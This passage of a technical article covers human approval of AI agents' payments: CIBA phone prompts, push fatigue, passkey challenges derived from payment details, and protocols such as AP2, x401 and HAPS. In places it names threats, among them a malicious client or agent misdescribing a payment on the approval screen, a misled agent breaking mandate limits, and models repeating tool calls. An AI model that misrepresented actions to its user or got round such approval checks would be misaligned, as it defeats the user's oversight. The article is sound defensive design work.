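4. The accounts server collects the result, either by asking repeatedly or after a notification. The authorization server can also deliver the result directly.

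The main fields of the request might be:

```
scope            = openid
login_hint       = u-20931
acr_values       = passkey
binding_message  = Norte 1850.00 EUR 7K2M
requested_expiry = 120
```

The accounts server takes "login_hint" from the subject in the access token, not from the tool's arguments.

The binding message should appear on both devices so that the user can check that the two copies match. The random part, "7K2M", distinguishes this request from another for the same sum. In MCP, the server could show the code on the laptop in a form with no fields: "Approve this payment on your phone. The code is 7K2M." An "accept" would mean only that Maya had finished with the form, and the MCP server would get her decision from the authorization server.

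Fernandez and colleagues recommend a short message in plain characters, and an authorization server may reject an unsuitable one. A short message may not have room for the bank account or a warning. Some schemes use the message for explanation as well as matching. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, requires the message to include a readable statement of purpose when a business asks for a person's identity details.

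While Maya decides, the accounts server polls the authorization server for the result at most once every five seconds, unless the authorization server sets another interval. The error "access_denied" means she refused, and "expired_token" means the request timed out. The accounts server should report these errors to the model differently, just as it distinguishes declining a form from cancelling it.

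The choice between a redirect and a prompt on the phone changes who can interfere:

| | Redirect in the laptop's browser | Prompt on Maya's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check | The client opens a page | The accounts server contacts the authorization server |
| What the client can influence | The address, the moment, and the page if it controls the browser | When a prompt appears, and for which payment, by making a tool call |
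| If Maya is at lunch | The sign-in page waits on her laptop | The prompt reaches her at the restaurant |
| Main danger | Someone completes the page from her open session | She approves something that she didn't start |

A redirect with a fresh passkey check stops the colleague at the laptop. The phone prompt also prevents him from approving the payment himself, but Maya could approve it for him if she doesn't read the prompt. Reading it might alert her that someone is using her computer.

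CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted prompts called the user code, a secret separate from Maya's password that she must give before the authorization server will contact her phone. The standard suggests waiving it for applications that have already established who the user is, including those that use CIBA for step-up. The case for waiving it is weaker for an agent, because the accounts server no longer trusts the earlier sign-in. But MCP forbids asking for such a secret in a form, so the server would have to open a web page to collect it, and the user would then have two checks to complete.

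### Repeated prompts and number matching

An attacker who can trigger prompts can keep sending them until the user gives in, a method known as push fatigue. In September 2022, Uber reported that an attacker with a contractor's password had tried to sign in repeatedly until the contractor accepted one of the prompts.

An agent can also send a person repeated prompts by accident. Maya ignores a prompt because she is driving, the request expires after two minutes, and the model calls the payment tool again. By the time she parks, she may have a dozen prompts, all apparently legitimate. The accounts server should allow only one open request per account and stop sending prompts after one refusal or two unanswered prompts. It should also tell the model what to do next. WorkOS includes "Do not retry automatically" in the message it returns, because some models otherwise repeat the call until they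 reach a limit. A dishonest client will ignore that instruction, so the server must still enforce its limits on prompts.

Number matching makes it harder to approve a prompt by reflex. The laptop shows a number, and the user has to type it on the phone before approving. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommended this in 2022 for organisations that use push prompts and can't yet adopt phishing-resistant methods such as passkeys. Microsoft made it compulsory for push prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

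Typing the number works better than choosing it from a list. If the phone offers three numbers and a tired user taps one at random each time, the chance of at least one match in three prompts is about 70% (1 − (2/3)³). If she has to type a two-digit number and guesses at random, the chance is about 3%. With CIBA's binding message, the user is supposed to compare two screens, but the standard doesn't require the phone to block approval if she hasn't. An authorization server would have to add the typing step.

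Number matching shows that whoever approved on the phone knew the number on the laptop. If a colleague starts a payment on the laptop while Maya is at lunch, she can't see the number, so she can't approve the payment by reflex. He could still call her and say, "The system needs you to enter 42." A malicious client can also display the number beside a false description of the payment, so the phone should show the amount and the payee as well.

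A passkey can replace the yes-or-no button. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a product that sends an agent's sensitive operations to a human supervisor, who authorises each one with a passkey. The description comes from Hypr, which sells the product. A passkey identifies the approver much better than pressing a button does, but it doesn't stop a supervisor from approving out of habit.

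### Does MCP allow a second sign-in through URL mode?

Since few clients handle the step-up challenge, WorkOS publishes a design that uses an ordinary web page. The agent calls a tool that deletes an environment:

1. The server saves a request tied to the user, the tool and a hash of the arguments. It expires after five minutes.
2. The tool's reply gives the model a link and asks it to pass the link to the user.
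3. The page checks that the signed-in user is the one who made the request, and demands a new sign-in if the last one is too old. The example allows 120 seconds for replacing API keys and zero for deleting an environment.
4. The page shows the action and its arguments. When the user approves, the server checks the age of the sign-in again.
5. The agent repeats the call with the request's identifier, and the server carries out the deletion once.

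The repeated check in step 4 deals with a user who signs in, leaves the page open and goes to lunch. A colleague who presses "Pay" within the time limit would still be able to make the payment, so for large payments the page should ask for the passkey when someone presses the button.

Anyone who copies the code should change how it hashes the arguments. It passes JavaScript's `JSON.stringify` a list of the top-level field names, which drops any nested field whose name isn't on the list. The example works because its argument is flat, but payments of 1,850 and 18,500 euros inside a "payment" object would both become `{"payment":{}}` and have the same hash.

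WorkOS sends the link as text, not through URL mode, so the model has to relay it correctly and the user loses the client's checks on the address. URL mode seems better, but under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "MUST NOT rely on URL mode elicitation to authorize users for themselves". This rule appears to forbid the accounts server from sending Maya to its own page to decide whether it may pay.

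The strict reading has some merit. Allowing a payment is a form of authorization, and the rule makes no exception for users who have already signed in. If every server ran its own permission system on web pages, clients and administrators could no longer tell from a token what an agent was allowed to do.

The surrounding text supports a narrower reading. A note in the same specification says that URL mode is not for "authorizing the MCP client's access to the MCP server", because the protocol has a separate sign-in process for that. It adds that the client's token stays unchanged. Maya's client already has permission to pay invoices, so the page adds a condition to one payment without giving the client any new permissions. The specification also permits payment flows in URL mode and requires the server to verify who opened the link, typically with help from the authorization server. Requiring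 a recent sign-in makes that check stricter.

The narrower reading is more convincing, though the rule doesn't mention step-up and the maintainers could settle the matter with a sentence. A builder can test a design by asking whether the page gives the client any access that its token doesn't:

| What the page does | Does the rule forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Signs in a user whose client has no token, after which the server accepts that client's calls | Yes |
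| Adds permission to pay invoices when the token allows only reading them | Yes, because the client needs a token with that permission |
| Requires a fresh sign-in and approves one payment that the token already allows | No |
| Requires one sign-in, then allows every payment for an hour | Unclear, because the page is starting to work like a grant of access |

To stay within the third case, the accounts server should check the token and its permissions both before it sends the link and when the client repeats the call. The page should send Maya to the usual authorization server for the new sign-in, compare the subjects, and record her decision for that payment only.

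WorkOS expects the step-up challenge to become a faster route once clients support it, with the approval page as a fallback for clients that don't. The page is still worth keeping for payments. After a challenge, the client receives a fresh token but still relays the question and the answer. On the page, Maya signs in and decides in the same place, so the client can't answer for her unless it controls her browser.

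## Getting one signed approval of a specific action

An ordinary passkey sign-in shows that someone unlocked Maya's key, but the signed data doesn't include Norte's name or the amount of 1,850 euros. If the server derives the passkey's challenge from the payment details, one fingerprint check gives evidence of both who approved and what they approved. European law has long required banks to link a customer's authentication to the details of the payment.

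### The European rule for payments

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how banks and other payment companies must authenticate their customers. For an online payment, Maya's bank normally has to check at least two of three things: something she knows, something she has, and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once. Article 5 adds a requirement known as dynamic linking:

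1. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The code must be specific to that amount and payee.
3. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee must invalidate the code.

One way to meet the rule is to calculate the code from the payment. Maya's banking app could hold a secret key *k* and compute:

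$$\text{code} = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{amount},\ \text{payee},\ \text{nonce})$$

The bank repeats the calculation with the payment it is about to make. If the amount has changed, the codes differ and the bank refuses.

The regulation doesn't require this method. Its preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), accepts one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic proofs. The EU's banking regulator, the EBA, adds that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank that texts a code with the payment details could therefore use a random code and store it with the amount and payee. Either method can stop a changed payment, but with a random code, the only evidence connecting the code to 1,850 euros is in the bank's database.

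The rule for batches is looser, requiring the code to be specific to the total and the payees. Suppose Maya approves 1,850 euros for Norte and 400 for a cleaning company. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same. A server that copies the European rule should therefore also link the code to each amount.

The regulation binds payment service providers, such as Maya's bank. It may also bind the accounts server, depending on that server's legal role, but any server can use the technique. In June 2023, the Commission proposed replacing the law behind the regulation with a new Payment Services Regulation, and the EU's Parliament and Council announced a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Builders who have to comply should check when the new text takes effect and what it requires for linking.

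### Maya's payment with a linked passkey

When the payment call arrives at 14:00, the accounts server builds a record of what it will ask Maya to approve:

```jsonc
{
  "purpose": "approve-payment-v1",
  "server":  "https://accounts.example.com",
  "account": ["https://login.example.com/", "u-20931"],
  "payment": {
    "invoice": "4417",
    "amount_cents": 185000,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "payee": "Norte Ltd",
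    "to_account": "<full number, ending 3072>",
    "from_account": "<full number, ending 8841>"
  },
  "nonce":   "<128 random bits>",
  "expires": 1791382200        // 14:10
}
```

As with the request state, the server has to write the record in the same form each time. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a protocol for purchases by agents, requires a standard method for this, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (which it cites as RFC 8785). The scheme fixes details such as field order, but the server still has to convert the amount to cents.

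The digest of the record becomes the passkey challenge:

$$\text{challenge} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical record})$$

The nonce makes the challenge unpredictable. It also gives two identical payments different challenges, so nobody can reuse a signature from October to approve an identical payment in November.

The rest of the exchange combines steps from the earlier sections:

1. The server sends Maya to its approval page in URL mode and checks that she is the user who made the request.
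2. The page shows the details from the record, and Maya presses "Pay €1,850.00 to Norte Ltd".
3. Her browser puts the challenge in the browser data. Her device checks her fingerprint and signs.
4. The server verifies the signature and stores it with the record and the signed data.
5. The client repeats the tool call, and the server checks the approval against the payment it is about to make.

The last step needs the most care. As with the request state, the server rebuilds the payment details instead of copying them from the stored approval:

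```python
def pay_if_approved(call, approval):
    record = {
        **approval.record,                    # purpose, server, nonce, expiry
        "account": subject_of(call.token),
        "payment": payment_details(call),     # rebuilt now
    }
    require(now() < record["expires"])

    browser = parse_json(approval.browser_data)
    require(browser["challenge"] == base64url(sha256(canonical(record))))
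    check_passkey(approval, record["account"])     # address, flags, signature

    answers.insert(id=record["nonce"], status="sending")   # fails if used
    bank.pay(record["payment"], idempotency_key=record["nonce"])
```

Suppose the amount becomes 18,500 euros at various points:

| What happens | What the server finds |
|---|---|
| The client repeats the call with 18,500 | The rebuilt record has a different digest from the signed challenge |
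| Someone also rewrites the challenge in the browser data to fit 18,500 | The signature doesn't match the altered browser data |
| Someone edits the stored record to say 18,500 | The edited record doesn't match the signed challenge |
| The page shows Maya 1,850 but gives her device the digest for 18,500 | Every check passes |

A random challenge would also stop the first change if the server stored the payment with the challenge and compared it with the repeated call, but it wouldn't reveal that the record had been edited. With a linked challenge, an outside investigator can recompute the digest and see that Maya's key signed a record for 1,850 euros.

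A reviewer should also test details other than the amount. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, Gervais suggests changing the destination after a valid confirmation, letting the approval expire, reusing it for a second transfer, and presenting it to another service. The record above has a field or a check for each case.

### The screen that showed the payment

In the last row of the table, Maya's signature is genuine and covers 18,500 euros, but she never saw that figure. Her device can't detect that the amount she saw differs from the amount she signed, because it receives only a digest. Keeping the passkey on a separate phone doesn't help either, because the passkey prompt normally names the website and not the payment. Malicious software in her browser or a dishonest accounts server could carry out this attack.

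Gervais therefore treats the approval screen as part of the security boundary. The European regulation similarly requires payment companies to protect the information the payer sees. If the authentication runs on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, these companies must use separated secure execution environments and have ways to detect altered software.

Secure Payment Confirmation, a draft W3C web standard, lets the browser, rather than the web page, display the payment. As Gervais describes it, the party that checks the signature compares the signed payment data with the transaction it expects. Suppose Maya's bank does the checking, and the accounts server gives the browser an amount of 1,850 euros but requests 18,500 from the bank. The bank sees the mismatch and refuses the payment. In the simpler design, the accounts server both writes the page and checks the signature, so Maya has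 no protection if that server is dishonest. She has to trust her browser in both designs.

The proof also depends on a correctly registered key, a trustworthy device and accurate supplier records. If a fraudster has already put his own account number in Norte's record, Maya will sign an accurate description of a payment that goes to him.

### How agent protocols collect a signed approval

Four designs for agents try to connect a person to a particular action. They differ in whose key signs and whose screen the user reads:

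| Design | What the signature covers | Whose key signs | Where the user sees it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Payments Protocol | A basket and its payment, or limits on them | The user's or the agent provider's; for a purchase made in the user's absence, the agent's too | A screen that no language model controls | Over 60 firms backed its launch |
| Rich Authorization Requests | A token that lists the permitted action | The authorization server's | The authorization server's consent page | A published OAuth extension that needs support at both ends |
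| x401 | Proof about a person; in Proof's product, approved terms as well | A key that the user's wallet controls | The wallet or the agent's interface | A draft with a few early implementations |
| Human Approval and Presence Specification | A statement that a person approved one action | The approval provider's, in iProov's service | The provider's page | Experimental, with two announced integrations |

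**Agent Payments Protocol.** Google announced this protocol, AP2 for short, in September 2025 for purchases by shopping agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records, called mandates. The checkout mandate tells the shop what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate tells the payment companies what they may charge. Suppose Maya asks an agent to buy an office chair for 240 euros while she waits:

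1. The shop signs the finished basket, including the price.
2. The agent sends the basket and payment details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code with no language model in it.
3. Maya reads the details and authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates with her key.
4. The payment companies check the payment mandate, and the shop compares the checkout mandate with the basket it signed. They return signed receipts.

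Both mandates depend on a hash of the shop's signed basket, so neither is valid for a different basket. AP2 also forbids shops from using signature methods that always produce the same signature for the same basket. Otherwise, someone who saw only the payment mandate could find out what Maya bought by comparing its hash with the hashes of likely purchases.

Maya may want the agent to buy the chair when the price drops below 200 euros, which could happen while she is away. In that case, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain her limits and the agent's public key. When the price drops, the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for the actual basket. The shop and the payment companies check that the purchase is within her limits. If the shop can't tell whether it is, it can return an error that brings Maya back to approve the purchase herself.

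AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows a "trusted agent provider" to sign with its own key on the user's behalf. The same company may also supply the trusted surface. The shop then relies on that company's assurance that Maya approved, which is weaker evidence than a signature from a key on her phone.

AP2 also prohibits the agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to prevent one permission from being used for several purchases, but a misled agent might break it. The company that issues the payment credential sees each attempt and can refuse the second if it keeps a record of used mandates.

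PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* lists American Express, Mastercard and PayPal among the firms behind the launch of AP2. Their support doesn't show how many purchases use the protocol. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, where two working groups will continue to standardise it. Articles from 2025 use the older names "intent" and "cart" mandates.

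**Rich Authorization Requests.** This OAuth extension lets a client ask permission for one action on one resource, as Vuppala explains in Biometric Update, instead of for a broad scope. For Maya's payment, the client could send:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "invoice": "4417",
  "amount": "1850.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "Norte Ltd"
}]
```

The authorization server shows these details on its consent page and issues a token limited to them. The accounts server then compares the token with the tool call and refuses 18,500 euros. The authorization server signs the token, so the signature shows that this server recorded an approval. Maya may have only pressed a button, unless the page also required her passkey.

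The client supplies the details, and the authorization server has no supplier records to check them against, so it can't warn Maya that Norte's bank account changed yesterday. The server must also be programmed to interpret "invoice_payment" before it can display it properly. The method is therefore better suited to a company that controls the client and both servers than to a public server that accepts any client.

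*x401* (Buchner and Agarwal) defines a way for a web server to require proof about a person before it answers an agent. The server normally signs its request for proof, which contains a nonce. The agent must pass this request unchanged to a wallet, a program or service that holds the user's credentials. The wallet returns a proof tied to that server and nonce, and the agent repeats its original call with the proof attached.

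The draft's sample request is for a bank customer credential with a certain level of assurance. It contains no amount or payee, and the draft leaves payments to separate protocols. A demonstration by Foundation likewise requests the proof and the payment separately, so approving one can't silently authorise the other.

Proof, the company that introduced x401, describes a product that goes further. It told Biometric Update that the agent shows the user the requested action, the user authorises it with a biometric check, and a hardware-protected key signs evidence linking the user's verified identity to the approved terms. The receiving service can check this evidence itself. But if the agent controls what the user sees, it could misdescribe the terms. A reviewer should find out which program draws the approval screen and whether its text comes from the same data that the key signs.

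An agent can also exchange an x401 proof for a short-lived token to use in later requests. Like any access token, this token reflects an earlier check, so a server that needs fresh approval of a payment should require a new proof.

The x401 draft is at version 0.2.0 and has reviewers from Okta, OpenAI and Visa. Proof's integration is in ChatGPT's app directory. Zetrix, a wallet maker, has specified its own implementation. It dates x401 to June 2026.

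**Human Approval and Presence Specification.** The biometrics company iProov published this specification, HAPS for short, in September 2026. Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents* describes it as a way to bind a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action. The following month, iProov launched a service that works like this:

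1. A policy program decides that an agent's action needs human approval and holds it.
2. iProov's service shows the named approver the exact action.
3. If the approver agrees, the service checks that a live person with the right face is in front of the camera.
4. iProov signs a single-use credential for that action, which releases it. If the amount or destination changes, the credential no longer matches and the action stays blocked.

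The approver doesn't sign anything with their own key, so the receiving company has to trust iProov about both the face and the approval. HAPS itself allows other kinds of proof. At a conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, iProov's Dominic Forrest argued that a passkey alone doesn't show whether a human or an agent authorised an action. His argument is reasonable for passkeys in software that the agent can operate, but weaker for a company-issued security key that requires a fingerprint.

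A face check has weaknesses too. Gervais warns that an attacker may replay a recording or inject false images into the capture process. A camera can also capture a face during ordinary use of a device, so NIST requires a separate deliberate act, such as tapping a button, to show that the person meant to authenticate.

iProov calls HAPS experimental and has published only a partial reference implementation. The service's first integrations are with agentgateway, an open-source gateway for agents, and Cerbos, which makes software that applies access policies.

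### Permission given in advance

Maya may not want to approve every routine bill. She could sign one rule for the next three months:

> Desk Assistant may pay up to €2,000.00 in total per calendar month to the suppliers listed here, at the bank accounts shown. This permission ends on 31 January 2027.

On 12 November, the assistant pays Norte 1,850 euros without asking Maya. The server checks that the payee and account are on the signed list and deducts the amount from the monthly limit, which leaves 150 euros. A payment of 18,500 euros would exceed the limit, so the server would ask her.

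Maya's signature proves that her key was used to approve the rule, and the server's records show that the November payment met the rule's conditions. Neither shows that she knew about the invoice, wanted to pay it or was at a computer at the time.

"Known suppliers" could mean any company the server has ever paid, so the signed rule should contain a fixed list of suppliers and their account numbers. Then, if Norte's account changes, Norte is no longer covered until Maya signs again. As with single-use identifiers, the server must check and update the monthly total in one step.

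European law already allows some standing permission. Maya's bank must authenticate her fully when she creates or changes a list of trusted payees, but may skip the check for later payments to them. It must also check the first in a series of payments of the same amount to the same payee, but may skip the rest. Payments of up to 30 euros are exempt too, within a cumulative limit of 100 euros or five payments. These exemptions are optional for the bank. Maya's rule is stricter than the article on trusted payees, which sets no limit on the amount.

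The main argument for standing permission is that users have to answer fewer questions. Gervais would let most agent activity proceed within an existing mandate and ask for new confirmation only for actions that are hard to reverse, move money or data outside the organisation, or widen the agent's permissions. He also reports that NIST no longer accepts prompts that ask people to compare two codes and press "approve", because people may approve without comparing. Some tasks also can't wait for an answer. AP2's documentation gives the example of buying concert tickets as soon as they go on sale.

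One argument against signed approval is that the user signs before the facts are known. South points out that authorising a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege, which limits a program to the access its current task needs. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, imagines an employee who approves an order for machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new delivery address. Tsipursky wants a fresh decision after any such change, and rejects treating a biometric match as permission for whatever the agent does next.

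Both positions can be right about different payments. Under Maya's rule, a misled agent can send at most 2,000 euros a month, and only to the listed accounts. Money sent to those accounts by mistake is easier to recover than money sent to a stranger, so the risk seems acceptable for small, regular bills. The server should still match each payment to an open invoice and notify Maya afterwards, with a link to end the permission. It should also require a fresh approval for the first payment to a new account, whatever the amount.

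A signed rule limits an agent only if the service that receives the agent's request checks every limit, because the signature doesn't enforce them. Proof says of its signed mandate, which can set a maximum amount and a time window, that "the agent cannot exceed it", but that depends on the same checks.

### What an approval record must hold

Suppose the bank sends 18,500 euros to Norte, and in December Maya says that she approved 1,850. An investigator would need the following from the accounts server:

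| Evidence | What it helps settle |
|---|---|
| The full record that Maya's passkey signed, in its exact form | Which payment the signature covers |
| The text and warnings on the page, with the version of the page's code | What the server meant her to see |
| The browser data, device data and signature | Whether her key signed, and whether the device reported a PIN or biometric check |
| Her public key, and how and when the server registered it | Whether the key was really hers |
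| Her account, her authority to pay and the client that made the call | Who could approve this payment, and which software asked |
| The times of the question, the answer and the payment | Whether the approval was still valid |
| The instruction to the bank and the bank's reply | What actually happened |
| A label for fresh approval or standing permission, with the signed rule if there was one | Whether Maya decided on this payment or only on the limits |

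The investigator computes the digest of the stored record, compares it with the challenge in the browser data, and verifies the signature with Maya's public key. They then compare the record with the instruction to the bank. If the amount is 1,850 in the record and 18,500 in the instruction, the accounts server made a payment that wasn't approved with Maya's key. If it is 18,500 in both, the dispute depends on what her screen showed, and the stored page text is only the server's version of that.

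AP2 has a similar procedure for disputes. The investigator recomputes the hash of the shop's basket, verifies both mandates and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. The shop and the payment companies can hold copies, so no single party controls all the evidence. Maya's accounts server could get some of the same benefit by sending her a copy of the signed record when she approves it. If the company later replaced its own copy, she could use hers to show that.

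A passkey signature doesn't record when it was made, so the time of approval comes from the server. The signed expiry time doesn't prove when Maya pressed the button. A company that expects disputes could have an independent timestamping service sign the digest immediately.

IETF's *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a common format for these records. The format is meant to establish whether the exact action should happen and which accountable person approved it. The document is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and expires in January 2027.

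The record should contain only what a dispute requires. Tsipursky and Gervais both advise against keeping raw biometric images or samples, which a passkey never sends to the server. Payment details can also be sensitive because they may show whom the company deals with. The company should limit who can read the records and set a date to delete them once the customer or bank can no longer dispute the payment.
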